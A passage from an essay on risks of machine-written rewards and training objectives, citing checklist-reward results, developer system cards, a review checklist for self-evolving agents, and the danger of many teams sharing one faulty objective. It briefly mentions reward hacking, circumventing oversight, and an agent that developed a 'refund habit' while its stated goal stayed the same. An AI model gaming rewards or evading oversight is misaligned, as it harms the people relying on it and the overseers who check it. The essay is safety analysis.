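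Dash and colleagues at Cohere divided the work between models and people. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote a checklist for each prompt, and another model judged the answers. People chose the formula that turned those judgements into a reward and the algorithm that maximized it. After 200 steps with the same judge, accuracy was 81.0% with checklists written by the model being trained, 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's, and 86.6% with the true requirements. Models therefore supplied much of what the reward measured, and their mistakes lowered accuracy.

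Reviews by Anthropic and OpenAI focus largely on the models that training produces. A 2026 Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a model, has sections on monitoring behaviour during training, reviewing training data and testing for reward hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its assessment of systemic risks to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. These reviews can catch a faulty objective through its effects on a model, but by then developers may have used the objective to train several other models.

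Shao and colleagues propose a checklist for changes to self-evolving agents that includes a permanent log, a safety test before each change takes effect, a way to restore an earlier version, and human review of any attempt to modify fundamental goals. That review would catch an agent that edited its instructions, but not the refund habit, which developed while the stated goal stayed the same.

### A familiar error with wider effects

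A sceptic could say that these risks are not a new kind. Krueger and colleagues classify the recommender's behaviour as a specification problem, meaning a gap between what designers measure and what they want. Majority voting measures agreement when the designers want correctness, and Absolute Zero's reward leaves out safety. People have always made such mistakes in hand-written rewards, and the usual remedies still apply: better measurements, tests on new data and human checks of the results.

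A faulty loss or learning rule can affect every model trained with it, whereas a bad reward for one robot affects only that robot. Other developers can already use the machine-discovered Disco103 and DiscoPOP in their own projects. People share hand-written methods such as DPO just as widely, but many researchers have had years to analyse them. A search like EvoMU's takes less than a day, so new objectives could soon appear faster than people can study them.

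Suppose ten teams each train a model, and each objective has a 5% chance of containing a serious, unnoticed fault. If the teams use ten independent objectives, there is a 40% chance that at least one model is faulty, but almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one objective, there is a 5% chance that all ten are faulty. The expected number of faulty models is 0.5 in both cases. But if a shared objective is faulty, no team has a sound model for comparison, which matters most when developers rely on models to judge each other's work.
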